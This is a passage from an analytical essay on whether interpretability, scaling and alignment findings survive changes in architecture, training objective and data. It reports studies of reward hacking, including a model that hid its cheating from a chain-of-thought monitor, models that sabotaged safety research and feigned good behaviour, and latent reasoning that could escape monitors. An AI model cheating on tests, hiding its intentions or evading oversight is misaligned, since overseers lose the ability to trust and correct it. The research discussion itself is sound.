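Large networks can get high scores for uninteresting reasons. In enough dimensions, even unrelated random data can have a high CKA. Researchers also often report the best match over all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs to choose from. Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected for both problems with a calibrated null, which You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, also use. The procedure shuffles which input in one network goes with which input in the other, finds the best score over all pairs of layers, and repeats this hundreds of times. The score $c$ that only about 5% of shuffles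 exceed becomes the new zero:

$$T_{\text{cal}} = \max\left\{\frac{T - c}{1 - c},\, 0\right\}$$

A raw score $T$ of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 therefore becomes 0.20. According to You and colleagues, this correction largely removed the tendency of larger models to look more alike by CKA, but the tendency remained for nearest-neighbour overlap. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on local neighbourhoods rather than on a whole geometry.

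You and colleagues accept the correction but think "local" is the wrong word. They compared 204 pairings of a language model with an image model, using photographs and their captions. Besides nearest neighbours, they examined the tree that joins all the inputs with the least total distance, which is a global structure. Larger models agreed more on which inputs the tree joined, even after calibration. They agreed much less on how long the links were. Only 35% of the agreement remained when a 10% mismatch in length cut a link's weight by almost two-thirds, and less than 6% remained when a 1% mismatch had the same effect.

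Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation that fits this pattern. They model a network's representation of an input $x$ as

$$f(x) = A\,\big(Z(x) \odot M(x)\big) + \eta$$

$Z(x)$ is a list of ones and zeros recording which attributes the input has, and it is the same for every network. $M(x)$ is the weight a particular network gives each attribute, $A$ holds the direction it assigns to each, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\eta$ is noise from limited data. An input will have largely the same neighbours in every strong network, because neighbours are inputs that share many attributes, but the distances between them will differ because $A$ and $M$ differ. Bangachev and colleagues found that features from sparse autoencoders often match better across models than raw activity does, and that common words match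 better than rare ones. If they are right, interpretability researchers would have to learn how a new architecture represents concepts, but the concepts themselves would be mostly familiar.

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) report a result that is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. They compared 14 language models with untrained copies that had random weights. The untrained networks had an average CKA similarity of 0.864 with one another, compared with only 0.612 for the trained ones. Much of the similarity between models could therefore come from their architecture rather than from what they learned.

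Shuffling the inputs can't detect this problem. Even a random network tends to give similar activity for similar inputs, so it scores well above a shuffled comparison. Usama and Chang's untrained networks shared 59% of their nearest neighbours and their trained ones shared 44%, while chance would give less than 1%. The calibrated null can rule out coincidence, but an untrained control is also needed to rule out the architecture as the cause. You and colleagues' comparison of photographs with captions is less open to this objection, because nothing in two untrained networks should connect a picture to its description.

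The evidence from untrained controls also conflicts. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, compared trained and untrained versions of a single pair of models, Qwen2 and FLAN-T5. The untrained pair again looked far more alike by CKA, at about 0.81 against 0.01 for the trained pair. But the trained pair looked more alike by nearest-neighbour overlap, at 0.18 or more against at most 0.06 for the untrained pair. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the CKA result to a few enormous activations in trained networks. That can't fully explain Usama and Chang's finding, because their neighbour measure agreed with CKA. The inputs may also matter, since Usama and Chang used 800 test questions from four benchmarks, which even a random network might sort by length and layout, while Cárdenas Piepereit used a few dozen short terms.

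These studies have a larger gap on architecture, because Usama and Chang's models are all transformers, and so are the language and image models that You and colleagues compared. The hypothesis covers any architecture, but these tests vary almost everything except architecture. The small Mamba and Pythia models remain the more direct evidence.

Networks with similar representations may still use the information differently. Usama and Chang split each model's layers at the point where a probe could first tell whether the answer would be correct. Average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They infer that findings about how models process input will transfer across architectures, while findings about late reasoning circuits probably won't. The first claim goes beyond their data, but the second is a fair warning, since late layers already differ so much among transformers.

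Cárdenas Piepereit trained a small network to translate one model's activity into another's. The experiment was small, but it tested more directly whether the second model can use the first's activity, which a similarity score leaves open. For three pairs of models, the translation identified the right question out of 20 in 45% to 50% of cases. Inserting the translated activity into the second model while it wrote had the intended effect on its output in only one pair, and there in 23% of trials.

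### Scaling curves

Architectures other than the transformer also show power-law scaling. In 2017 researchers at Baidu found that error fell as a power of the amount of training data in recurrent language models, image classifiers and speech recognisers. Better architectures lowered the error without noticeably changing the exponent. RWKV's developers later trained 45 models of different sizes and found that the best results also lay close to a power law.

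The constants do change. In the 2020 OpenAI study that Byrnes cites, LSTMs matched transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones, where attention's longer memory helps. Researchers at Google later compared about ten architectures and found that the best at a small scale was not always the best at a larger scale.

The benefit of a new architecture depends heavily on which constant it changes in the formula $L(C) = L_\infty + aC^{-b}$. Suppose $b$ is 0.05. Lowering $a$ by 5% then has the same effect as using about 2.8 times as much computation, at every scale. If an architecture instead raises $b$ to 0.06, its advantage grows with scale. With a thousand times more computation, the part of the error that training can remove falls by 34% rather than 29%. One small training run can't distinguish these cases, so a forecaster would need results at several sizes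 before extending the new curve.

### Reasoning that never becomes text

A new architecture threatens the finding that models have a readable chain of thought more than any other finding about present models. A transformer with 80 layers can carry out at most 80 layers of dependent steps before it produces a token. The top of the stack connects to the bottom only through tokens, so any longer chain of reasoning has to pass through text at least once and leave some written trace. That text may still be incomplete or dishonest, as it was when models gave plausible reasons without mentioning the shortcut they had used.

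Mamba leaves this cause in place, as one of Ruthenis's readers noted, and so does RWKV. Their state passes from token to token without becoming text, but each layer can only scale it and add to it, which severely limits the reasoning it can support. An older kind of recurrent network puts its state through a full nonlinear step at every token, so it could carry out 1,000 dependent steps while reading 1,000 tokens, without writing anything. For this purpose, the important distinction is whether engineers can train the updates in parallel, not whether the network is a transformer or a recurrent network.

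In latent reasoning, a model feeds its internal vectors back in as input instead of writing out its steps. In 2024 researchers at Meta built Coconut, a model that reasons this way. They started with a small language model that wrote out its steps, then replaced those steps with vectors, a few at a time, over successive stages of training. Coconut was less accurate than written reasoning on school mathematics problems. It was more accurate on logic puzzles that require looking ahead, possibly because a vector can represent several candidate next steps at once, whereas a written token commits the model to one.

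Researchers could try to read the vectors with a probe or a tuned lens. The "Bob" experiment gives some hope, because its probes recovered the right answers from a model that was giving wrong ones. But the experimenters knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples to fit the probes to. A person reading a chain of thought can notice a plan that nobody thought to look for. A monitor for a latent-reasoning model would lose that advantage unless interpretability improved a great deal.

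Readability can also decline without a new architecture. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitorability, roughly how well an observer can tell what a model is doing from its chain of thought, had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. A model that still reasons in text could become harder to monitor because it does more in a single pass and writes less down, or because what it writes becomes a worse guide to what it does. In the earlier example of the invented monitor, re-weighting could correct for the first change but not the second. Developers therefore need to measure monitorability again for each new model, even if the architecture stays the same.

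### Verdicts

The verdicts below assume that the training data and objective stay the same. For recurrent models, the feature-matching evidence comes from networks with fewer than 200 million weights and the steering evidence from networks with up to 7 billion, so both findings are much less certain for frontier models.

| Finding | Mamba or RWKV | Latent reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Error falls smoothly with scale | Intact | To be re-measured |
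| The constants of the scaling curve | To be re-measured | To be re-measured |
| Networks contain readable features | Intact for simple features, to be re-measured for abstract ones | To be re-measured |
| Steering and probes work | To be re-measured | To be re-measured |
| Particular circuits, especially in late layers | To be re-measured | To be re-measured |
| Long reasoning leaves a readable trace | To be re-measured | Undercut |

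## A different training objective

The Mamba and Pythia models had similar features, but both had learned to predict the next token of the same text. A new objective could change a network more than a new architecture would, because the objective determines which information is useful to encode and which outputs training makes more likely.

### Four objectives

Next-token prediction adds up the pretraining penalty over a whole passage:

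$$L_{\text{next}} = -\sum_t \ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. If the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after "The capital of France is", that token adds 0.11 to the total. To lower the total, a network has to encode anything in the earlier text that helps predict the rest, including the writer's mood and purpose. A program can then generate text by sampling tokens from the network's probabilities. During pretraining, nothing the network outputs affects the text it receives next, so training doesn't select outputs for their effects on the world.

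Diffusion language models learn to restore damaged text. In a common version, the training program picks a fraction $t$ between 0 and 1, hides each token with probability $t$, and has the network guess all the hidden tokens at once:

$$L_{\text{diff}} = -\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{hidden}} \ln p(x_i \mid \text{visible tokens})$$

Suppose $t$ is 0.5 and the program hides "cat" and "mat" in "the cat sat on the mat". If the network gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, the penalty is 2 × (1.61 + 0.51) = 4.24. BERT learned in a similar way, but with a small, fixed share of the tokens hidden. Because $t$ can be close to 1, a diffusion model also learns to write from scratch, starting with every token hidden and filling in a few per round. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie et al., 2025) reported that a diffusion model with 8 billion weights performed about as well as a Llama 3 model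 of the same size.

This objective still trains the network to produce what people write, but it could make a chain of thought less trustworthy. Only text passes from one round to the next, so reasoning that takes many rounds must leave a trace in that text. However, the model can fill in its answer before its reasoning. Some versions also erase tokens and replace them, so a monitor would have to read the text from every round.

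A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), the method at the centre of LeCun's proposed successor, predicts a representation of the missing part instead of the part itself. One encoder, $f$, turns the visible part $x$ into a vector. Another, $\bar f$, does the same for the hidden part $y$, and a predictor $g$ guesses that vector from the first:

$$L_{\text{JEPA}} = \lVert g(f(x)) - \mathrm{sg}(\bar f(y)) \rVert^2$$

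The symbol $\mathrm{sg}$, for "stop-gradient", means that training treats the target as fixed. If the prediction is (0.9, 0.2) and the target is (1.0, 0.0), the penalty is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. In a video of a car passing a tree on a windy day, a network that predicts pixels is penalized for every leaf it gets wrong. A JEPA encoder can omit the leaves from its representation, so the predictor doesn't have to predict them.

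The same freedom allows a useless solution, in which the encoders give every input the same vector and every prediction is perfect. To prevent this, developers commonly make $\bar f$ a slow-moving average of $f$, or add a penalty when the vectors vary too little. A trained JEPA outputs a vector rather than text or an action, so it needs another component to turn its predictions into behaviour, such as a planner that tries possible actions in the model and picks those with the best predicted result.

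Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, which Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x, y)\,]$$

where $x$ is a task, $y$ is an attempt by the model $\pi_\theta$, and $r$ is the score. If a correct sum scores 1 and the model gets 20 out of 100 attempts right, $J$ is 0.2. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model's probabilities. This objective favours encoding whatever helps the score, and it favours any output that raises the score, whether or not a person would ever have produced it.

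The formulas for imitation and reward can be hard to tell apart. When answers are scored 1 or 0, the simplest reinforcement update is the next-token update applied to the model's own successful answers. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used this overlap in *Ring-Zero* when training a model with a trillion weights. Between two stages of reinforcement learning, they collected the model's shortest correct answers, trimmed them, and trained the original model on them with the ordinary next-token penalty. A developer could truthfully call that step imitation, although every answer had been selected using reward.

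### Vision models with different objectives

The effect of changing the training objective is easier to isolate in image networks than in chatbots, because researchers can train one architecture on the same pictures with different objectives. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (Kornblith et al., 2021) tested several penalties for misnaming the object in a picture and found that the resulting networks differed clearly only in their last few layers. *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* (Grigg et al., 2021) changed the objective more, comparing a network that learned to name objects with one that learned, without labels, to match altered versions of the same picture. The middle layers were again similar, and the last few diverged sharply.

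*Objective Drives the Consistency of Representational Similarity Across Datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025) tested whether models that represent one set of pictures similarly also represent other sets similarly. This held more reliably for models trained without labels than for models trained to name objects or match pictures to captions. The test was less controlled because it compared existing models, which differed in more than their objectives. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust a similarity score from a single set of inputs.

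Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, tested whether a shared objective can make different models more similar. They froze image encoders that had learned in different ways and trained the same kind of predictor on each to forecast the representation of the next video frame. This setup is only a stand-in for JEPA, which trains the encoder too. One encoder had learned by restoring hidden patches of pictures and another by matching pictures to captions. On most tasks, the predictors for these two encoders grew more similar during training to a reference predictor built on a third encoder.

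The predictor built on a ResNet, a convolutional network, did not. Li and colleagues attribute this to its architecture, but the model was also much weaker, succeeding 26% of the time at planning how to push a block, against 90% for the reference. The Platonic hypothesis is about capable models, so this failure is only weak evidence against it.

These studies suggest that readable features in the middle layers would often survive a change of objective, while late layers would need to be studied again. They provide little evidence about conduct, because none of the encoders had a training objective that involved actions.

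### Byrnes's imitation argument

Byrnes argues that an AI's training objective greatly affects how it behaves. In *Foom & Doom 2*, the sequel to the post that predicted a brain-like successor, he reasons that random outputs almost never prove a theorem or build a company, so a system that does these things must have some way of finding the right outputs. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), he claims that only two ways work in practice. The system can learn what a skilled person would do and do it, or it can search for actions that achieve its goals.

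Pretraining works by imitation, turning observations directly into behaviour. When the next letter in the training text is "a", the network becomes more likely to output "a" in that context. Byrnes thinks nothing like this happens in people. Hearing a sentence involves predicting sounds, while saying it involves sending commands to the mouth, and there is no simple way to convert one into the other. A pretrained model copies without any motive, but Byrnes thinks people copy each other only because they want to. Someone might take up skateboarding because a person they admire does it, or avoid it because a person they despise does it.

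A model therefore learns capability and decent conduct together. People who write kindly don't usually turn on others when circumstances change, and a model that reproduces their writing mostly reproduces that pattern too.

A reward learner gets only facts from watching people. Byrnes imagines one seeing a man, Ahmed, queue for ice cream. It learns that queuing is possible, that Ahmed gets ice cream after a few minutes, and that nobody minds. If it already wants ice cream, it now knows how to get some, but nothing it saw makes it want to follow the custom of queuing or care whether Ahmed gets his. Byrnes thinks people find this hard to accept because human social instincts make fitting in feel like a natural result of understanding others. He expects a powerful reward learner without those instincts to treat people as one more complicated mechanism to exploit. Even a reward meant to discourage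 lying would teach it to avoid getting caught.

Byrnes applies the argument to chatbots by dividing a pretrained model's behaviour into lasting niceness, niceness that would end in betrayal given the opportunity, and everything else, such as rudeness and incoherence. RLHF removes much of the rudeness and incoherence. It doesn't change the ratio of lasting to treacherous niceness, because raters can't tell the two apart, but training on human text had already made that ratio favourable. Reinforcement learning on checkable results then selects for success by any means, and Byrnes expects this to make the ratio worse. Better training might reduce this effect, but he doubts it can eliminate it.

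Byrnes uses what he calls a somewhat made-up example to show how much competence comes from imitation. He guesses that the probability of a model answering correctly when asked for a difficult proof is $10^{-50}$ before training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning on checkable results. On these numbers, pretraining doubles the probability about 156 times and all later training doubles it about 8 times. Pretraining therefore accounts for about 95% of the doublings, close to the 99% he claims for imitation.

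However, 8 doublings are enough to change a model's behavior substantially, because they multiply a probability by about 300. If a pretrained model would cheat on a task in one attempt out of 1,000, the same increase would make it cheat in about 30% of attempts. Correct proofs are extremely rare among all possible outputs, so finding them takes pretraining. Honest and dishonest ways of finishing a task are both common in human writing, so later training can make a model favor one with much less effort. Even if Byrnes is right that imitation supplies nearly all of a model's competence, reinforcement learning could still determine how it behaves.

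### How far reinforcement learning changes a model

Byrnes also argues that reinforcement learning changes a model's weights much less than pretraining does. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged in the models studied. The figure was 86% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on written examples left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged.

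Part of this effect comes from rounding. Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001, which is a large change for a very small weight. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, scaled the threshold to each weight and found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after fine-tuning on examples.

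Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that in a single training step about 99% of the weights received a non-zero gradient, but about 99% of them kept the same value once the computer rounded them for use. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 for its rounded value to change, and a typical step moves it by about 0.000003, so the change would take some 26 steps in the same direction. The training program keeps a more precise copy of the weights in which small moves accumulate, and *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the share of changed weights grows as training continues.

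The number of changed weights is therefore a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Researchers have tested abilities more directly by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Suppose a base model, one with pretraining only, solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Reinforcement learning raises its success rate on one to 60% and lowers the other to zero. The average score on a single attempt rises from 5% to 30%, but the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 128 attempts falls from 99.9% to 50%. Yue and colleagues found that models with reinforcement learning did better than base models when given few attempts at problems in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, but worse when given many. On one mathematics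 benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In one check of 25 hard problems that the base model rarely solved, it had produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24, so lucky guesses don't explain the pattern.

Other results are more mixed. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that the curves crossed on competition mathematics for a model with 7 billion weights but not for one with 32 billion. On logic puzzles, which are probably rarer in pretraining text, both models could solve problems after reinforcement learning that their base models could not. Tang and colleagues report that the range of problems their trillion-weight model could solve grew during an early "discovery" phase, which was followed by a long "sharpening" phase.

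Studies of models' internals are just as divided. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a model with 1 billion weights through 13 stages of reinforcement learning on arithmetic. Probes for mistakes in its reasoning worked about equally well throughout, scoring between 0.80 and 0.84, while its activity at the final answer changed clearly. The model's score with 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a difference of only three problems out of 128. By contrast, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 reasoning features that were inactive early in training and active by the end. Reinforcement learning may have built them, or the model may rarely have needed them before.

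*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning could make a model better at steps it can already do, until it can complete long chains of them. This may explain much of the conflict. A model that gets each of ten steps right half the time will complete the chain in 0.1% of attempts. At 90% per step, it will succeed in 35%. That is close to the jump in Byrnes's guesses, and people could reasonably describe it as either a new ability or an old one made reliable. The evidence supports the claim that reinforcement learning in today's models builds on what pretraining supplies. It doesn't show that this will remain true with much more reinforcement learning, and Byrnes says that it might not.

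### Reward hacking under reinforcement learning

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran the clearest test of whether more optimisation leads to more reward hacking. They trained language models to score well with a learned judge, and used a larger judge as a stand-in for what people really want. The true score roughly followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

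where $d$ measures how far the model had moved from its starting point, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. It rises at first, peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and then falls, even while the learned judge's score is still improving.

More recent language models have found competent ways to cheat, unlike those described by an imagined critic in Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2*, which become harmless when pushed this hard because they just print "bean bean bean". *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker et al., 2025) describes an OpenAI model that learned to make coding tests pass without solving the problem. When the researchers penalised it for writing about cheating in its chain of thought, it learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of runs on one set of research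 tasks but in fewer than 1% on a broader set. METR, an evaluation group, suggested that this was partly because o3 could see the whole scoring program in the research tasks.

So reward hacking depends on how easy the reward is to exploit as well as on the amount of reinforcement learning, and developers can fix flawed tests. Anthropic said in *Introducing Claude 4* (2025) that its new models were 65% less likely than Claude Sonnet 3.7 to use shortcuts and loopholes on tasks prone to them. That is the company's own figure, but it supports Byrnes's view that better training can reduce this kind of misbehavior.

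Learning to cheat can also change how a model behaves in other settings. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) taught a model ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks where they worked. The model learned to cheat, and in other settings it also began to sabotage safety research and feign good behaviour. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but mostly didn't develop the other behaviours. A plausible explanation is that the model had learned from human writing that cheats tend to be bad people. If so, a successor that had never seen human text might cheat just as often without developing those other behaviours.

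### Present models as evidence about reward learners

Present models already receive a lot of reinforcement learning, so we should be able to learn something about reward learners from them. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it described the model's reinforcement learning as "pretraining scale". One commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* made this case against Byrnes, arguing that the growing share of reinforcement learning should make him less certain that capabilities come mostly from pretraining and that older studies will stay relevant for long. The commenter also suggested that a system built on human imitation might keep human-like goals even as it became better at pursuing outcomes. The trillion-weight model fits this suggestion to some extent. Tang and colleagues gave it no human examples of reasoning during reinforcement learning, and it still wrote in what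 they call an anthropomorphic style, though a human-like style is weak evidence of human-like goals.

Byrnes replies that he thinks most of the computation in this kind of reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts, with relatively few changes to the weights. He also asks what would happen if millions of language models spent the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed box and had to invent new science. He thinks they would have to use results to decide which new ideas to keep, and that the influence of pretraining would fade as discoveries accumulated. The commenter points out that humans in the box would also judge ideas by results, but would keep their social instincts. Whether a model could do the same is still an open question.

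Greenblatt, replying to *Foom & Doom 2*, said that RLHF, interpretability and methods for controlling untrusted AI could transfer to a system like MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned games from reward. If developers also build language models into such a system, as he expects, experience with today's mixture of imitation and reward will be directly relevant. That experience is much weaker evidence about a system trained without imitation, because every chatbot in these studies was first trained on human text. The closest evidence about such a system comes from older game-playing programs. One paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing, which is clear reward hacking, but a program like that has no general character to study.

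In the verdicts below, a JEPA planner is a system that picks actions to meet a goal its developers specified. It could meet a badly specified goal in an unintended way, so one cause of reward hacking would remain. It could also choose actions whose results its model predicts wrongly, and these errors would have to be measured separately. Where the verdict on character is "undercut", the successor could still be kind if developers found a reward that produces kindness, which Byrnes is working on.

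| New objective | Helpful, human-like character | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring hidden human text, then today's reinforcement learning | Intact | Intact |
| Next-token prediction, then far more reinforcement learning | To be re-measured | Tendency intact, frequency to be re-measured |
| Predicting representations, with a planner choosing actions | Undercut | To be re-measured |
| Reward from the start, with no imitation | Undercut | Tendency intact, frequency to be re-measured |

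## A different source of data

A system that learns from reward and has never seen human behaviour differs from a chatbot in both its objective and its data. These can vary independently, because a reward learner can be trained on the same reward whether it starts from human records or from random weights. Board games show most clearly how much the starting point matters, since DeepMind built players of both kinds.

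### Go with and without human games

AlphaGo Lee, the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by learning to predict the moves of human experts. Its successor AlphaGo Zero started from random weights and learned only by playing against itself. Its network looks at the board and outputs a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$, and an estimate $v$, between −1 and 1, of whether the current player will win. A search program then uses the network to explore many continuations, which gives it better probabilities, $\pi_a$. At the end of the game, $z$ is 1 if that player won and −1 if not. Training lowers the penalty

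$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \ln p_a + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where the last term discourages large weights $\theta$. Suppose the search gives two moves probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the network had given them 0.5 and 0.4, and the network's estimate was 0.2 for a player who went on to win. The first two terms are then 0.64 and 0.76. As the network improves, so does the search that uses it, which supplies better targets for the next round.

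*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0 after three days of training. This result is weak evidence about the effect of human data, because the programs differed in architecture as well as training data. When the researchers trained both architectures on the same games, two improvements in the new one each added about 600 points on the Elo scale of playing strength. A player with a 1,200-point lead would win about 999 games in 1,000.

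AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it had AlphaGo Zero's architecture and reinforcement learning algorithm, but its training started from human games. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89 games to 11. Master also kept some hand-designed inputs and an older way of evaluating positions, so human games may not explain its defeat. The match still shows that a system can reach the highest level without human games.

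The cleanest swap experiment used a second copy of AlphaGo Zero's network. Silver and colleagues trained it on games from an online server to predict the human player's move instead of the search probabilities. This copy was stronger at first, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. When both networks were tested on professional games, the human-trained network's first choice matched the professional's move 54.3% of the time, and the self-taught network's matched 49.0%. Picking at random from 200 legal moves would give 0.5%. So the self-taught network matched professionals about 90% as often as the human-trained network did, without having seen a human game. A larger self-taught network, trained for 40 days, reached 51.3%.

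Much of professional play therefore seems to follow from the game itself. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard corner sequences, then came to prefer variations that professionals had not known. But it learned things in a different order from people. Human beginners learn very early about "ladders", long capturing sequences that can cross the whole board, while AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training.

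### Human concepts in AlphaZero

Agreement on moves doesn't show that a network has human concepts. AlphaZero, which learned chess by the same kind of self-play, allows a more direct test. Networks trained on human data could have picked up human concepts from it, but AlphaZero had no human data.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used chess concepts that people had written as formulas. Some came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and the researchers wrote another 116 themselves. One simple concept is whether a player still has both bishops. For each concept, they fitted a linear probe to AlphaZero's activity on up to 100,000 positions from human games, then tested it on held-out positions. They repeated this at every layer and at many points in AlphaZero's training.

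The probes could recover many of the concepts at least partly. They did much worse on the raw board and on an untrained network, so training had made the information easier to extract. In many cases accuracy stayed low until about training step 32,000 of a million, then climbed quickly. In the finished network, it typically rose over the first 10 of 20 blocks of layers and then levelled off. In a longer preprint from 2021, McGrath and colleagues found similar development in a second training run and tried to use the human concepts to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who was winning. Early in training the best predictor was material, the value of the pieces each side has left. King safety and mobility became important only later.

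Linear probes recovered some human concepts less accurately as AlphaZero became stronger. The probe for Stockfish's measure of threats improved and then got worse. After about 100,000 training steps, material also became harder to recover from the later layers. AlphaZero may have replaced these concepts with better ones, or its later layers may have dropped information they no longer needed for choosing a move. A linear probe can't distinguish between these explanations. It also can't show that AlphaZero used a concept, only that the network's activity correlated with the concept.

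The positions also came from human games, where human concepts are most likely to apply. A network could have quite different features for positions that people rarely reach.

### Concepts that people did not have

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't. They first compared the network's activity on its own games with its activity on grandmasters' games. In two late layers, the activity varied along more independent directions on AlphaZero's games than on the grandmasters', which suggested that human play lacked some of AlphaZero's knowledge.

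To find individual concepts, they used the lines of play that AlphaZero's search had considered. If $z_t^+$ is the network's activity at step $t$ of the line it preferred and $z_t^-$ its activity at the same step of a line it rejected, they looked for a vector $v$ such that

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^+ \geq v^\top z_t^- \text{ for every } t$$

Keeping $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of $v$'s entries, small leaves most entries at zero. The result is a simple direction that is more active when AlphaZero follows its plan than when it doesn't. The researchers kept a vector only if it was new compared with human games and examples of it helped another AI system learn.

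Schut and colleagues then gave four leading grandmasters puzzles based on these concepts, showed them AlphaZero's solutions to some, and tested them again on others. Their 2023 preprint reports that the grandmasters' scores, measured by agreement with AlphaZero's moves, rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%. These percentages are consistent with tests of 12 puzzles for three players and 16 for the fourth, which would mean gains of five, three, two and one puzzles. With so few puzzles, it is hard to tell whether the players learned the concepts or got used to AlphaZero's style.

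In one puzzle, most players would capture a pawn near the enemy king and press the attack. AlphaZero withdraws its queen to regroup on the other side of the board, which is slow but the only way to keep its advantage. Schut and colleagues say this concept is hard to name without oversimplifying it. They suggest that people learn which ideas belong to which kinds of position, while AlphaZero combines the same ideas more freely. If so, much of its extra knowledge consists of new uses of familiar concepts, and an expert could learn it from examples.

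This is encouraging for interpretability, but the method made an encouraging result more likely. The researchers discarded concepts that another AI system couldn't learn and gave the rest to some of the best chess players in the world, so the study doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. If a successor were trained without human data, a list of its features with human names would probably cover much of what it represents but leave out some of what makes it better than people.

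### Changing what a language model reads

To learn where a chatbot's character comes from, researchers have to change the text it is trained on. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained language models with 6.9 billion weights on varying amounts of writing about how AI systems behave. Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave noticeably more. Adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but didn't remove them.

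This is fairly direct evidence that a model's conduct depends on what its pretraining text describes. The added documents were synthetic, so text can apparently shape conduct whether a person or a model wrote it. A successor trained mostly on the writing of earlier AI systems could therefore keep a human-like character, since those systems learned to write from people. But it could acquire a worse character if that writing described AI behaving badly.

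*Absolute Zero* (2025) changes the later stage of training instead. The method needs no human-written tasks or answers, because the model invents its own coding problems. It then has to work out what a program outputs for a given input, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs. A computer runs the code for each proposed task before adding it to the collection, to check that the code works, is safe and gives the same result every time. Running code also supplies the correct answer, so no person has to mark the model's work.

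Despite its name, the method starts with a pretrained language model, which also supplies the first tasks. Human text therefore still influences which tasks the model proposes, at least early on. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, started from random weights. *Absolute Zero* is thus no evidence that a system could learn to reason about programs without human writing.

### Images and the brain

Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, used 224 image models to predict the activity recorded in brain scans of people looking at pictures. Convolutional networks and transformers predicted it about equally well when the researchers held other factors constant. So did models with very different objectives, such as matching pictures to captions or learning from pictures alone. The images a model had trained on made more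 difference than its architecture or objective.

The finding about data is firmer than the one about objectives. According to *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (2026), earlier work on similarity to brains and behaviour found that the objective, too, often matters more than architecture.

Similarity to the brain is also a narrow measure. Chen and Bonner (2025) found in *Universal dimensions of visual representation* that reducing each network to fewer than 10 of the dimensions it shared most widely with other networks hardly changed its similarity to the brain. Two models could therefore score the same and differ in nearly everything else they represent. So while Conwell and colleagues' result is a good reason to re-measure features when the data changes, it is a weak reason to skip re-measuring them when the architecture changes.

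### What depends on human text

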